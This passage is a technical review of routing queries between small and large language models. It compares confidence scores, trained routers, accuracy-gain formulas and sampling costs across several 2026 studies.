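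The format of the answer could account for even more. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) compared token scores for the same answers in different surrounding text. The AUROC was 0.568 with the answer in a bare context and 0.757 in a slot labelled "Guess:". The score from the "Guess:" slot ranked answers better in all 20 settings. The difference of 0.189 comes from the surrounding text alone and is nearly twice the improvement Nguyen observed between datasets. A better score on TriviaQA is therefore weak evidence that log-probability works well on new topics, since it may just work better on short answers.

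Generation-side signals also get worse on unfamiliar material in other tasks, although Nguyen claims in a summary of the paper that they "transfer or improve". *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) found a clear loss when a model had to pick out names of companies and similar entities. The probability of the whole output had an AUROC of 0.839 on familiar text, 0.661 on news and 0.626 on tweets. A score restricted to the tokens of the names themselves started lower, at 0.801, but fell only to 0.690 on news and 0.721 on tweets. Leaving out tokens that did not carry the answer therefore helped only on the unfamiliar text.

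Pishehvar and colleagues tested whether log-probability measures something about the model beyond the difficulty of the question. They used 250 GSM8K problems, with Gemma-3 1B as the small model and Gemma-3 12B as the large one, and measured difficulty by the number of calculation steps in the reference solution. A real router could not use this measure, because counting the steps requires the solution. The small model's token log-probability predicted the model's errors with an AUROC of 0.647, compared with 0.649 for the number of steps.

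Two scores can have the same AUROC and still flag different questions, so this result does not rule out Nguyen's explanation, even though a count of steps contains no information about the model. The large model's errors help to tell the two scores apart. The number of steps also predicted those errors (AUROC 0.633), as a measure of general difficulty should, but the small model's log-probability did not (AUROC 0.490). If log-probability measured only difficulty, it should have predicted both models' errors. This difference supports Nguyen's view that log-probability is specific to the model that produced the answer, although it was also a weak signal in this experiment.

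For signals taken from the question, a change of topic alone may do less harm than Nguyen's experiment suggests. *LLM Router* (2026) trained a router on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it reads the question and before it writes anything. The router was trained on the science and mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro and tested on those from the humanities and social sciences. It lost only 0.74 percentage points of accuracy, the smallest loss of any router in the test. When the training data left out every question from HLE (Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions), accuracy on HLE fell by 11.43 points.

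In the HLE test, routers based on the meaning of the question had an AUC of at most 0.554, close to what Nguyen's router scored on TriviaQA, while the activation router had 0.637. Both kinds require training and decide before an answer exists, but the activation router ranked unfamiliar questions noticeably better. Training on labels therefore does not inevitably cause the collapse that Nguyen found. The collapse may have more to do with how little a text embedding contains about what models can do.

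Embeddings can also fail even when the topic doesn't change. Pishehvar and colleagues tried a router that looks up the most similar past questions and checks how the models did on them. Its AUROC was 0.908 on synthetic arithmetic problems, but the embeddings there had a 0.98 correlation with difficulty because harder problems had more digits and more operations. They predicted that the method would fail on a dataset where difficulty is less visible in the wording, and its AUROC there was 0.518. If TriviaQA questions all seem about equally hard from their wording, a router that uses their embeddings would have little information about difficulty, regardless of where its labels came from.

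A ranking that holds on new questions may still not give a usable routing rule. *SeLMRoute* (2026) describes a router that characterises each question and then measures how uncertain that characterisation is. This uncertainty helped rank difficult questions within familiar data, but a fixed threshold set on that data gave no meaningful gain in accuracy on an unseen domain. Nguyen's AUROC figures also measure only ranking, so a rise from 0.681 to 0.782 does not mean the same threshold would work on both datasets.

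### Signals available before the answer

Log-probability routing adds a delay that AUROC doesn't measure. The program can read the score only after the small model has answered, so every escalated question first goes through a local run that the trained router would have skipped.

Self-assessment is the zero-shot signal most like the trained router, since both work before the small model answers. Nguyen classes it as generation-side because it uses the small model's own token probabilities. Its AUROC ranged from 0.562 to 0.720, which overlaps with the trained router's range of 0.620 to 0.676 on MMLU-Pro. Skipping training is therefore harder to justify for a service that cannot wait for a full answer and knows what kind of questions to expect. Nguyen also recommends the trained router when the questions are known and stable and the decision has to be almost instant.

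Nguyen cites research on two biases to explain why self-assessment does worse than log-probability. Language models became overconfident when they saw their own earlier answer, and lost too much confidence when they saw advice that contradicted it. Log-probability avoids both biases because it does not require the model to judge itself. But Nguyen's self-assessment prompt comes before the model has answered, so there is no earlier answer for it to see. A simpler explanation is that the model has less information before it has tried to answer.

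Nguyen's proposed improvement is retrieval-conditional self-assessment. The program searches a knowledge base for text similar to the question. If the best match is similar enough, the program adds it to the prompt before asking whether the model can answer correctly. If not, it uses the same prompt as it would without a search. It doesn't tell the model that the search found nothing, because that could push the model towards NO whether or not it could answer correctly. Always adding the retrieved text did not give the same improvement.

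On Qwen, retrieval with a similarity threshold of 0.70 raised the AUROC of self-assessment from 0.562 to 0.599. With a threshold of 0.60, it was 0.511, worse than without retrieval and barely above chance. The lower threshold admits less relevant text, which may have misled the model about what it could answer. The largest gain Nguyen reports for the method is 0.069.

The method's sensitivity to the threshold weakens its claim to be zero-shot. Finding that 0.70 works better than 0.60 requires a set of questions labelled by whether the model answered correctly, and the method was supposed to make such labels unnecessary. The best threshold may also change over time, because Nguyen used a fixed knowledge base, while one in a working service would grow as the large model answered escalated questions.

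If self-assessment serves as a first filter before log-probability, every question pays for the self-assessment, and only those that the filter escalates at once save the time of a full local answer. If the filter takes time s, a full answer takes time g, and the filter escalates a share f of the questions, the average wait becomes shorter only if

f > s / g

Nguyen found that self-assessment is 3 to 10 times faster than generating an answer, so the filter saves time only if it escalates at least 10% to 33% of questions. With an AUROC of around 0.6, it would escalate many questions that the small model could have answered.

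The two signals could instead be combined into a single score, but Nguyen found that simply averaging signals made the ranking worse. This can happen even when every signal contains some information. Suppose one signal has an AUROC of 0.71 and another has 0.56, their errors are unrelated, and the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. Their average then has an AUROC of 0.69, because the weaker signal adds as much noise as the stronger one but much less information. Under these assumptions, averaging improves on the stronger signal only if the weaker one has an AUROC of at least 0.59.

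In Nguyen's tests, self-consistency with two samples worked on Llama and Mistral but was useless on Qwen, so a formula that included it would have helped with some models and hurt with others. Pishehvar and colleagues combined semantic entropy with log-probability on GSM8K. The combination was slightly better than semantic entropy alone at finding questions that only the large model could answer (AUROC 0.749 against 0.734), but slightly worse at predicting the small model's errors (0.852 against 0.871).

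Better weights would solve the problem in principle. In the example with AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.56, the best possible weighting gives 0.72, slightly above the stronger signal alone. But finding those weights requires answers that someone has already marked right or wrong, and a service that has such answers can also use them to train a router.

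## How much accuracy or money does a confidence score save?

AUROC measures how well a confidence score separates the small model's errors from its correct answers. Sending a question the small model got wrong to the large model improves accuracy only if the large model gets it right. Routing also saves money only if computing the score costs less than the large-model calls it avoids.

### Errors the large model can correct

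Pishehvar and colleagues distinguish three targets a score might predict. A fixable error is a question the small model gets wrong and the large model gets right. A small-model error is any question the small model gets wrong. A large-model success is any question the large model gets right.

These targets differ a great deal on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems on which they paired Gemma-3 1B with Gemma-3 12B. Their accuracy figures imply this division of the 250 problems:

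| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 71 | 22 |
| Small model wrong | 50 | 107 |

The small model got 157 problems wrong, and the large model solved only 50 of them. Escalating the other 107 costs money without improving accuracy. Escalating the 22 problems that only the small model solved replaces correct answers with wrong ones.

A score computed from the small model alone does not separate the 50 from the 107 well, since the small model's confidence is likely to be low on both. With ten samples per problem, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.871 for small-model errors but only 0.734 for fixable ones. It also predicted the large model's failures, with an AUROC of 0.639, presumably because problems that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Pishehvar and colleagues consider small-model errors the fair test of such a score, but a router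 needs to find the fixable ones.

The router did best when it sent the 56% of problems with the highest entropy to the large model. Accuracy rose from 37.2% with the small model alone to 52.8%, compared with 43.5% for random routing at the same rate and 48.4% for the large model alone. The reported rates imply that the large model corrected 45 of the 50 errors it could fix and got 6 problems wrong that the small model had answered correctly. Both models still failed on more than half of the roughly 140 escalated problems.

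### From AUROC to accuracy

Bouchard derived a formula that converts AUROC into accuracy gained over random routing. The derivation is short when there are only two models.

A program ranks the questions by the small model's confidence, giving each a rank ρ between 0 (least confident) and 1 (most confident). To escalate a share t of the questions, it sends those with ρ below t to the large model. Let U₁ be 1 if the small model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and define U₂ the same way for the large model. Escalating a question changes the number of right answers by U₂ − U₁, which is +1 if only the large model is right (a fixable error), −1 if only the small model is right, and 0 otherwise.

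Now average over every escalation rate from 0 to 100%. The program escalates a question whenever t is above ρ, which happens at a share 1 − ρ of the rates. Random routing escalates each question half the time on average. The program therefore escalates the question ½ − ρ more often than random routing does, and its average gain in accuracy is

G = mean of (U₂ − U₁)(½ − ρ) = mean of U₁(ρ − ½) − mean of U₂(ρ − ½)

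AUROC can now replace the ranks. Let a₁ be the small model's accuracy. On average, a right answer ranks above half of the right answers and above a share AUROC₁ of the wrong ones, so its mean rank is ½a₁ + (1 − a₁)AUROC₁. Subtracting ½ leaves (1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − ½). Only right answers count towards the mean of U₁(ρ − ½), and they make up a share a₁ of the questions, so that mean is a₁(1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − ½). The same argument applies to the large model, whose accuracy is a₂. The result is

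G = a₁(1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − 0.5) − a₂(1 − a₂)(AUROC₂ − 0.5)

Both AUROCs use the small model's score. AUROC₂ is the probability that this score is higher on a random question the large model gets right than on a random one it gets wrong. If AUROC₂ is above 0.5, the program tends to send the large model the questions that model is worst at, and the formula subtracts the resulting loss in accuracy.

The factor a(1 − a) is largest when accuracy is 50% and approaches zero as accuracy nears 0% or 100%. In Bouchard's tests, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 4.4% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. At that accuracy, even a perfect AUROC₁ would contribute only 2.1 percentage points.

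G is an average over all escalation rates, so the gain at the rate a service uses can be higher or lower. Bouchard also notes that the same escalation rate can lead to different costs, since some questions have longer and more expensive answers.

### What log-probability adds on MMLU-Pro

Nguyen reports accuracy at several escalation rates, averaged over the three local models. The local models alone score 35.8% and Claude alone scores 78.7%. The random-routing figures below are calculated from those two scores.

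| Questions escalated | Random routing | Log-probability | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44.4% | 45.3% | 0.9 |
| 40% | 53.0% | 55.8% | 2.8 |
| 60% | 61.5% | 65.1% | 3.6 |
| 80% | 70.1% | 74.1% | 4.0 |

There is no gain at 0% or 100%, where every router does the same thing. Joining the points with straight lines gives an average gain of about 2.3 points over all rates.

With log-probability's average AUROC of 0.681, the small-model part of the formula gives a gain of 0.358 × 0.642 × 0.181, or about 4.2 points. The actual gain is 1.9 points smaller, which implies an AUROC₂ of about 0.61. The local models' log-probability apparently also predicts which questions Claude gets wrong, which removes nearly half of the potential gain.

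One of the three-model averages used in this calculation doesn't match the individual results. The accuracies Nguyen gives for Qwen, Llama and Mistral average 36.8%, but the routing table lists 35.8%. If 36.8% is the right starting accuracy and the other rows are correct, the average gain falls to 1.9 points and the implied AUROC₂ rises to about 0.64.

According to Nguyen, routing in the 80% row preserves 94% of the cloud model's quality and cuts cloud cost by 18%. Random routing at the same rate would preserve 89% of the quality. To reach 74.1% accuracy, random routing would have to escalate about 89% of the questions, so routing by log-probability saves about one cloud call in ten at that accuracy. The same calculation for the other rows gives savings of 10% to 14%.

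Each successive row escalates another fifth of the questions, and the rise in accuracy gives Claude's lead over the local model on that fifth. From the least to the most confident fifth, Claude leads by 47.5, 52.5, 46.5, 45 and 23 points. The first four leads are hard to tell apart because each has a sampling margin of roughly ±5 points, so log-probability does little to sort the bottom 80% of answers. Most of its value comes from picking out the top fifth, where the local model is much better than usual but still well behind Claude.

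Bouchard's condition for the best threshold turns these leads into a decision about money. At the threshold,

(large model's accuracy − small model's accuracy) / cost of a large-model call = λ

where both accuracies are for questions scored exactly at the threshold, and λ is the least accuracy per dollar that the owner will accept. On each of the lower four fifths, Claude adds one right answer for about every two calls. On the top fifth, it takes 4.3 calls. An owner who would pay for three calls to get one more right answer should therefore escalate the lower 80% and keep the rest. One who would pay for five should send everything to Claude, and one who would pay for only one should use the local model throughout. At this level of detail, log-probability gives the owner only one useful option between the two extremes.

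Nguyen also reports that when 80% of queries are escalated, Qwen preserves 97% of cloud quality and Mistral preserves 92%. If Claude scored 78.7% in both cases, random routing at the same rate would preserve 91% with Qwen and 88% with Mistral. Much of Qwen's advantage over Mistral therefore comes from its higher accuracy, which would help even if its confidence score were useless.

Bouchard's results suggest that gains of this size are typical. His length-normalized probability ranks answers in the same order as mean log-probability. The table gives the results of using this score in two-model cascades, averaged over the model pairs his program chose at different budgets. The last row gives the calculation from Nguyen's figures.

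| Test | AUROC₁ | AUROC₂ | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.747 | 0.637 | 2.8 |
| MMLU | 0.786 | 0.665 | 2.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.756 | 0.666 | 1.7 |
| SimpleQA | 0.709 | 0.591 | 0.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.645 | 0.635 | 0.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (Nguyen) | 0.681 | about 0.61 | 2.3 |

Bouchard reports a larger gain of 2.1 to 8.2 points for two-model cascades over the best affordable single model, but this includes the benefit of mixing two models at all. When the budget is too small to use the expensive model on every question, a single cheap model leaves money unspent, and even random routing can use that money to send some questions to the expensive model.

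### Equal AUROCs, unequal gains

On GSM8K, semantic entropy had an AUROC₁ of 0.871 and an AUROC₂ of 0.639. From these values, the formula gives an average gain of 5.2 points. Pishehvar and colleagues measured the gain at six escalation rates. If we join their measurements with straight lines and set the gain to zero at 0% and 100%, the average over all rates is about 5.3 points, so the formula fits their data well. The last column below gives the formula's result for the other scores they tested.

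| Score | AUROC₁ | AUROC₂ | AUROC for fixable errors | Calculated gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.871 | 0.639 | 0.734 | 5.2 |
| Entropy and log-probability combined | 0.852 | 0.608 | 0.749 | 5.5 |
| Log-probability | 0.647 | 0.490 | 0.648 | 3.7 |
| Number of solution steps | 0.649 | 0.633 | 0.522 | 0.2 |

Log-probability and the number of solution steps find the small model's errors equally well, but routing by log-probability gains 3.7 points while routing by the number of steps gains almost nothing, because the large model also fails on the problems with the most steps. For the same reason, combining entropy with log-probability gives a slightly larger gain than entropy alone, even though the combination is worse at finding small-model errors. In this table, ranking the four scores by their AUROC for fixable errors gives the same order as ranking them by gain,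 but ranking them by AUROC₁ does not.

Bouchard showed the same effect by simulation. He built artificial scores that all had an AUROC₁ of about 0.90, then varied how much each score depended on the model's own correctness versus the share of the other models that failed the question. On MATH, shifting the weight from the model's own correctness to the other models' failures raised AUROC₂ from 0.720 to 0.931 and turned an average gain of 2.9 points into a loss of 0.7. On SimpleQA, a gain of 3.5 points became a loss of 1.6, so a score that is excellent at finding the small model's errors can still route worse than chance.

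The simulated scores also help to explain why adding a third model rarely helps. With the real scores, allowing more than two models did not improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 points. With simulated scores based only on each model's own correctness, a third model added between 0.4 and 1.1 points on four of the five tests. This advantage disappeared when the scores depended heavily on shared difficulty, because too many questions then went from model to model without getting a correct answer.

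Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) had already studied this weakness in theory in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* They observe that confidence-based routing often works remarkably well even though it doesn't account for the later model's errors. They also note that it can fail, for example when the later model is a specialist that works well on only some inputs. The small model's low confidence is then a poor guide for routing because it doesn't indicate whether the question falls within the specialist's field.

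When the large model stays the same, AUROC₁ can still be a good guide to which small model to use. Bailo (*System Switch*, 2026) tested nine decision models, which choose from a list of options without writing text and have 0.15 to 9 billion parameters. Each model picked commands in the video game Doom, and a larger reasoning model, Qwen3.6-35B, replaced the 30% of decisions in which the small model was least confident. Bailo ran each model with the options in fixed order and in shuffled order. Across these 18 cases, the rank correlation between AUROC₁ and the gain over random routing was 0.87. The cases are not independent, since each model appears twice and all the models answered the same questions.

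In the fixed order, a model called Laya had an AUROC₁ of 0.89, and routing raised its accuracy from 56% to 75%, which was 15 points higher than with random routing. Another version of Laya, with an AUROC₁ of 0.77, gained 5 points over random routing. Kev 9B and Strands Decider, with AUROCs of about 0.6, gained nothing, although they were among the most accurate of the nine models on their own. Bailo had picked Laya and the 30% rate on the same questions he used to measure the gain. When he picked the model and the rate on some games and tested them on others, the gain was 13 points in the fixed order and 8 with shuffled options.

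A high AUROC₁ is not enough to ensure a large gain from routing. In the same study, doomGemma, a model trained on the task, had an AUROC₁ of 0.86 but gained only 3 points over random routing. It was already right 86% of the time, which makes a₁(1 − a₁) about half its maximum. Routing also lowered total accuracy from 86% to 84%, because the reasoning model was right on only 69% of the questions.

The gain also depended on the choice of large model, and a less accurate one can give a larger gain if its mistakes differ from those of the small models. With its reasoning switched off, Qwen3.6 scored 58% and Laya's gain fell from 15 points to 7. Gemma 4, a different reasoning model, scored only 50%, but the gain with it was 13 points. Without reasoning, Qwen3.6 often made the same mistake as the small models, which was to collect items when it should have done something else. This mistake accounted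 for 97% of its errors.

Bailo counts an answer as right if it agrees with a set of hand-written rules, which never recommend exploring. The results are also offline. Escalating 30% of decisions was impossible in actual play because the reasoning model wrote a median of 1,300 tokens per decision, while the game required a new decision every half second.

### Difficulty and headroom

If a confidence score only measures how hard a question is, a program might be able to get the same information from the question alone. Pishehvar and colleagues therefore compare every score with a ranking by difficulty. On GSM8K, semantic entropy predicts the small model's errors much better than the number of solution steps does, with an AUROC of 0.871 against 0.649. On a separate sample of 150 problems, the figures were 0.863 and 0.621.

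The same score failed the test on synthetic arithmetic. Pishehvar and colleagues generated chains of calculations and defined difficulty as the number of digits multiplied by the number of operations, which can be extracted from the question with a simple text search. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.830, and difficulty had 0.839. They had initially accepted the entropy result as a success and withdrew it only after comparing it with difficulty. When they sampled new answers to the same 96 problems, entropy scored 0.867 and difficulty 0.830. Since new samples alone had moved entropy's AUROC by 0.037, they treat differences below about 0.04 as noise.

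Their verdict of a tie may be slightly too harsh on entropy. It is based on predicting the small model's errors, but difficulty also predicted the large model's failures better than entropy did (0.791 against 0.722 and 0.714), which is a disadvantage for routing. The formula gives entropy an average gain of 2.8 points in one run and 3.7 in the other, compared with 1.5 and 1.1 for difficulty. With 96 problems, a lead of one to three points is one to three answers, so this is weak evidence that entropy is better, but it suggests that the two should be compared on fixable errors or on the gain itself.

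Difficulty predicts fixable errors poorly because they are most common on problems of medium difficulty, where the large model's advantage is greatest. Pishehvar and colleagues also tried scoring each problem by how often fixable errors occur among others of similar difficulty, which could in principle identify these medium-difficulty problems. The score's AUROC for fixable errors on GSM8K was 0.499, no better than chance, perhaps because the number of solution steps is only a rough measure of difficulty.

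They also recommend checking the headroom before testing any score. A perfect router answers correctly whenever at least one of the two models does. Its advantage over always using the large model is therefore

P(small model right and large model wrong)

On GSM8K this is 22 of 250 problems, or 8.8 points. On synthetic arithmetic it is 2 of 96, or 2.1 points, so no score could have made the router noticeably more accurate than the large model. The gap between the two models was 27 points on synthetic arithmetic and only 11 on GSM8K, so we can't infer the possible gain from routing from the gap alone.

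This check applies to accuracy, but most services use a router to save money. On synthetic arithmetic, a perfect router could match the large model's 65.6% accuracy while sending it only 27% of the problems. Routing may therefore still be worthwhile when there is little accuracy to gain, if the large model is expensive and the owner would accept equal accuracy.

The headroom on GSM8K may also be inflated. An accuracy of 48.4% is low for a 12-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, and the program may have cut off some solutions before the final number because it stopped every answer after 256 tokens. If the large model had solved more of the 22 problems that only the small model got right, the router would have had less room to beat it. The GSM8K result therefore needs confirmation with longer answers. The finding that entropy predicts the small model's errors better than difficulty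 does depends less on the large model.

Headroom can be large even when the two models are equally accurate. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) reports tests in 15 African languages, in which a model must decide how the meanings of two sentences are related. Switching to a more expensive model helped on 37.5% of examples and hurt on 39.7%, and the paper concludes that a router has no overall benefit to allocate. Random routing would indeed gain nothing on average, but the expensive model was 14.5 points better on Amharic and 22 points worse on Igbo, so a program that simply checked the language could gain from using both models.

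### What extra samples cost

Semantic entropy is the strongest single score in the GSM8K test, but it requires several answers from the small model to every question. The break-even rule of Pishehvar and colleagues, γ > k / (1 − r), turns the number of samples k and the cost ratio γ between the two models into a limit on the escalation rate r:

r < 1 − k / γ

The table shows this limit for several pairs of models. For the Gemma models, Pishehvar and colleagues estimate the cost ratio from model size. The other ratios come from Bouchard's average costs per question at May 2026 prices. In those pairs, the small model is Llama-3.1-8B and the large one is the most accurate of his eight models on each test.

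| Large model and test | Cost ratio γ | Limit with 1 sample | Limit with 5 | Limit with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B, GSM8K (small model: Gemma-3 1B) | 12 | 92% | 58% | 17% |
| GPT-oss-20B, MMLU | 6.4 | 84% | 22% | Never cheaper |
| Llama-3.3-70B, TriviaQA | 9.1 | 89% | 45% | Never cheaper |
| DeepSeek-V3, MATH | 23 | 96% | 79% | 57% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 51 | 98% | 90% | 80% |

With one sample per question, routing can escalate almost any share of questions and still cost less than sending them all to the large model. Taking ten samples is worthwhile only if the large model is very expensive, and on MMLU and TriviaQA it costs more than sending every question to the best model. The table assumes that ten samples cost ten times as much as one. They would cost less if the provider charged for reading the question only once, particularly when the question is long and the answer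 short.

With ten samples on GSM8K, the router reached its best accuracy, 52.8%, at a cost of 10 + 0.56 × 12, or 16.7 small-model answers per problem. The large model alone costs 12, so the service would pay 39% more for 4.4 points more accuracy.

Pishehvar and colleagues then tried fewer samples. In this run, semantic entropy predicted small-model errors as well with five samples (AUROC 0.865) as with ten (0.862), but less well with three (0.791). A router that combined entropy with log-probability, using five samples, reached 50.8% accuracy at a cost of 9.8 when it escalated 40% of the problems. This was 2.4 points more accurate than the large model and 18% cheaper. When it escalated 50%, it reached 52.0% at a cost of 11.

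The extra samples also improve the answers that the service keeps, because the small model's final answer is the one most of its samples agree on. The small model's accuracy was 31.2% with three samples, 36.4% with five and 39.2% with ten. Part of this gain may be noise, since an earlier run with ten samples gave 37.2%. Still, the gain means that comparing only AUROCs understates how much sampling can help.

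Pishehvar and colleagues did not test a one-sample router, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Taking five samples and escalating 50% of the problems costs 11, and a one-sample router could escalate 83% for the same cost. If the small model's accuracy with one sample is 31.2%, as it was with three, random routing at that rate would reach about 45.5%. Log-probability would have to add 6.5 points to match the 52.0% from five samples, but its average gain by the formula is only 3.7 points. Five samples are therefore probably worth their cost on these mathematics problems.

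Using a single sample becomes more attractive when the large model is only a few times more expensive than the small one. With GPT-oss-20B on MMLU, a router that draws five samples could send at most 22% of questions to the large model and still cost less than using the large model alone, compared with up to 84% for a log-probability router, which needs only one sample.

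## Can a better-trained estimator beat the free signal?

When a service can generate only one answer per question from the small model, its free signals are log-probability and the other scores computed from token probabilities. Nguyen's trained router did no better than log-probability on familiar questions, but it was a simple regression that used only the question as input. A stronger estimator could also use the answer, the token probabilities or the small model's internal state. Its developer could train it to predict something more relevant to routing.

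### What an estimator can see

Trained estimators learn from past questions with graded answers. They differ in what they can use when a new question arrives.

| Input | Access the owner needs | When the score is ready |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Its text | Before the answer |
| The question and the answer | The text of both | After the answer |
| Token probabilities | A model or service that reports them | After the answer |
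| Internal activations | The model's weights | Before or after the answer |
| A confidence token the model has learned to write | The weights, and hardware for fine-tuning | With the answer |

RouteLLM and Hybrid LLM use only the question, while FrugalGPT's scorer uses the question and the answer. Someone who runs an open model on a laptop can use all five inputs, but a service that rents its small model may receive only text, or text with a few token probabilities.

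### Routers that see only the question

Two large comparisons from 2026 suggest that better training does little for routers that see only the question. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 391,645 graded answers from 33 models for *LLMRouterBench*. In one part of the test, routers chose among 20 models with about 7 billion parameters each. The leading routers were almost equally accurate, and they came close to the accuracy of a rule that sends every question in a dataset to the model with the best average on that dataset. Most of what these routers achieve may therefore come from recognising the type of question, such as mathematics or code.

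On 410 of the test questions, at most three of the 20 models answered correctly. For these questions, a router called Avengers, which groups similar questions and has no neural network to train, picked a correct model 24.6% of the time. EmbedLLM, which trains a compact representation of each model, did so 23.2% of the time. Picking at random would succeed at most 15% of the time, so both routers captured a little information about individual models.

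In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. One of the simplest, k-nearest neighbours (kNN), finds the past questions whose embeddings are most similar to the new question's and picks the model that did best on them. Its accuracy averaged 76.95%, against 77.01% for the best method, and it was within 0.4 points of the best on every benchmark. Pairs of leading routers often chose different models, in some cases on up to 70% of questions, but the questions that only one of the pair got right were split almost evenly between them.

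A perfect router, which always picks a model that answers correctly if there is one, would have scored 10.6 to 29.4 points higher than the best real router. Part of this gap could be luck. If nine models guess independently on a question with four options, at least one is right 92% of the time, and the perfect router's answer is then counted as correct. Lu and colleagues checked for this by drawing ten answers from each model and counting the model as right only if most of them were. About 93% of the gap remained. This check removes luck that varies from run to run, but not a lucky guess that a model repeats every time.

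More than half of the gap came from questions that few of the models could answer, although these made up only 9% to 43% of each benchmark. The routers chose much the same models for these questions as for the rest, favouring those with the best overall record. Lu and colleagues conclude that the routers had mainly learned how good each model is on average.

They then tried to raise the limit with better training. They increased the number of training questions from 23,027 to 302,371, each with graded answers from nine models, used a larger text-reading model, and fine-tuned it for routing. Together, these changes raised the accuracy of eight routers by an average of 1.24 points, leaving them 13 points below a perfect router. kNN reached the same average accuracy of 69.4% with the same data and the larger text-reading model, but no fine-tuning.

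Choosing among many models is harder than deciding whether to escalate, so these results don't measure how well a question-only router would work with one small and one large model. But the kNN result suggests that the question text limits such routers more than the training method does. Lu and colleagues suggest giving routers evidence from a first attempt, such as a confidence estimate or part of an answer, and a cascade already has this evidence.

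The lookup of past outcomes that Pishehvar and colleagues tested is also a nearest-neighbour method. It can use the large model's record, which the small model's confidence cannot reflect, and it doesn't need several answers from the small model. But its AUROC fell from 0.908 to 0.518 when the wording of the queries revealed less about their difficulty.

A service can check for this problem in advance by measuring whether questions with similar embeddings are also similarly difficult. kNN did well on benchmarks that mix many kinds of question, where a question's nearest neighbors are a better guide to its difficulty than they would be in a service whose questions all look alike.

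### Nine scores in the same cascades

Bouchard compared free and trained scores under the same conditions. He used eight models, from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B up to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and split each test's questions in half 50 times. For each split, he used one half to train the estimators and then choose a pair of models and a threshold for each of 500 budgets. He measured the resulting accuracy on the other half.

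Five of the nine scores are free. One is mean token negentropy, which averages the entropy-based score 1 − H / log K over the answer. The other free scores are the minimum of that same score over the answer, the probability margin, the minimum token probability and length-normalized probability.

Each of the four trained scores pairs one of two inputs with one of two targets. The input is either the five free scores or an embedding of the question and the model's answer. The target is either whether the current model was right or the benefit of escalation, which is the next model's correctness minus the current model's. The training sets had 527 to 999 labelled questions, depending on the test.

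The table gives the gain in percentage points over the best single model at the same budget. Part of every gain comes just from mixing two models, but every column uses the same comparison model, so the differences between columns reflect the scores.

| Test | Mean token negentropy | Best free score | Free scores, trained on correctness | Free scores, trained on benefit | Embedding, trained on correctness | Embedding, trained on benefit |
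|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.93 | 3.93 | 3.90 | 3.89 | 2.33 | 2.30 |
| TriviaQA | 5.72 | 6.50 | 6.61 | 6.62 | 5.27 | 7.20 |
| MATH | 2.80 | 2.81 | 2.44 | 3.02 | 2.13 | 3.46 |
| SimpleQA | 8.22 | 8.22 | 7.45 | 7.79 | 6.18 | 7.60 |
| LiveCodeBench | 7.01 | 7.09 | 5.98 | 6.48 | 4.65 | 7.32 |
| Average | 5.54 | 5.71 | 5.28 | 5.56 | 4.11 | 5.58 |

The embedding score trained on correctness did worse than mean token negentropy on all five tests, by 0.45 to 2.36 points. This estimator uses more information than Nguyen's router, because its input includes the answer as well as the question. But an embedding represents what an answer means, and a wrong date or city can have an embedding much like that of the right one. The token probabilities indicate how much more likely the model was to produce that date or city than the alternatives.

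Training a regression to combine the five free scores didn't help much either. When trained to predict correctness, the combination did worse than mean token negentropy on every test except TriviaQA. All five scores summarise the same token probabilities, so the regression may have little to add.

The embedding score trained on benefit is the only one that clearly beat the free scores on any test. It beat the best free score by 0.70 points on TriviaQA, 0.65 on MATH and 0.23 on LiveCodeBench, but trailed it by 1.63 on MMLU and 0.62 on SimpleQA. Averaged over the five tests, its lead over mean token negentropy was 0.04 points, or less than one answer in 2,000. Owners therefore have little reason to expect an improvement from training this estimator unless they first test it on their service's own questions.

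Choosing the wrong free score can reduce the gain by more than that. The average gain for the five free scores ranged from 5.04 points for minimum token probability to 5.54 for mean token negentropy. On TriviaQA, however, minimum token probability was the best of the five. Labelled questions can therefore help the owner pick a free score, even without training an estimator. Bouchard's program also used labels to set the threshold for every score, so even the cascades built on free scores relied on labels in this experiment.

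The experiment is weaker evidence about models that run on a laptop. With mean token negentropy, the program's most frequent choices were pairs that started with GPT-4o mini, GPT-oss-20B or DeepSeek-V3 rather than one of the 7- to 8-billion-parameter models. A smaller model's token probabilities might be less reliable, which would give a trained estimator more room to improve on them.

### Why the training target matters

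For the embedding scores, changing the target from correctness to benefit added 1.3 to 2.7 points on every test except MMLU, where it made almost no difference. The inputs and the number of training questions stayed the same.

Suppose half the questions are obscure, and the small model answers 20% of them correctly while the large model answers 25%. On the other half, the small model gets 50% and the large model 90%. The service can escalate at most half of all questions. An estimator trained on correctness gives the obscure questions the lowest scores, so the program escalates those. Accuracy is then (25% + 50%) / 2, or 37.5%.

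An estimator trained on benefit learns that escalation adds 5 points on the obscure questions and 40 on the others. The program therefore escalates the others, and accuracy is (20% + 90%) / 2, or 55%. Random routing would give 46.25%. In this example, the estimator trained on correctness routes worse than random, even though it estimates correctness perfectly.

Bouchard's benefit estimator is a ridge regression, which is an ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large weights. If x is the input and U₁ and U₂ are 1 when the current and the next model are right and 0 otherwise, training finds the weights w and constant b that minimise

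Σ (U₂ − U₁ − w·x − b)² + α‖w‖²

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The prediction estimates the average gain in accuracy from escalating questions like this one, which is the quantity an owner should compare with the cost of the call. Jitkrittum and colleagues had proposed this target in their 2023 analysis of when confidence-based cascades fail.

The target matters less when the inputs are the free scores. In that case, switching from correctness to benefit added at most 0.58 points, probably because the current model's token probabilities contain little information about the next model. An embedding can represent the topic, which may help predict where the next model is stronger.

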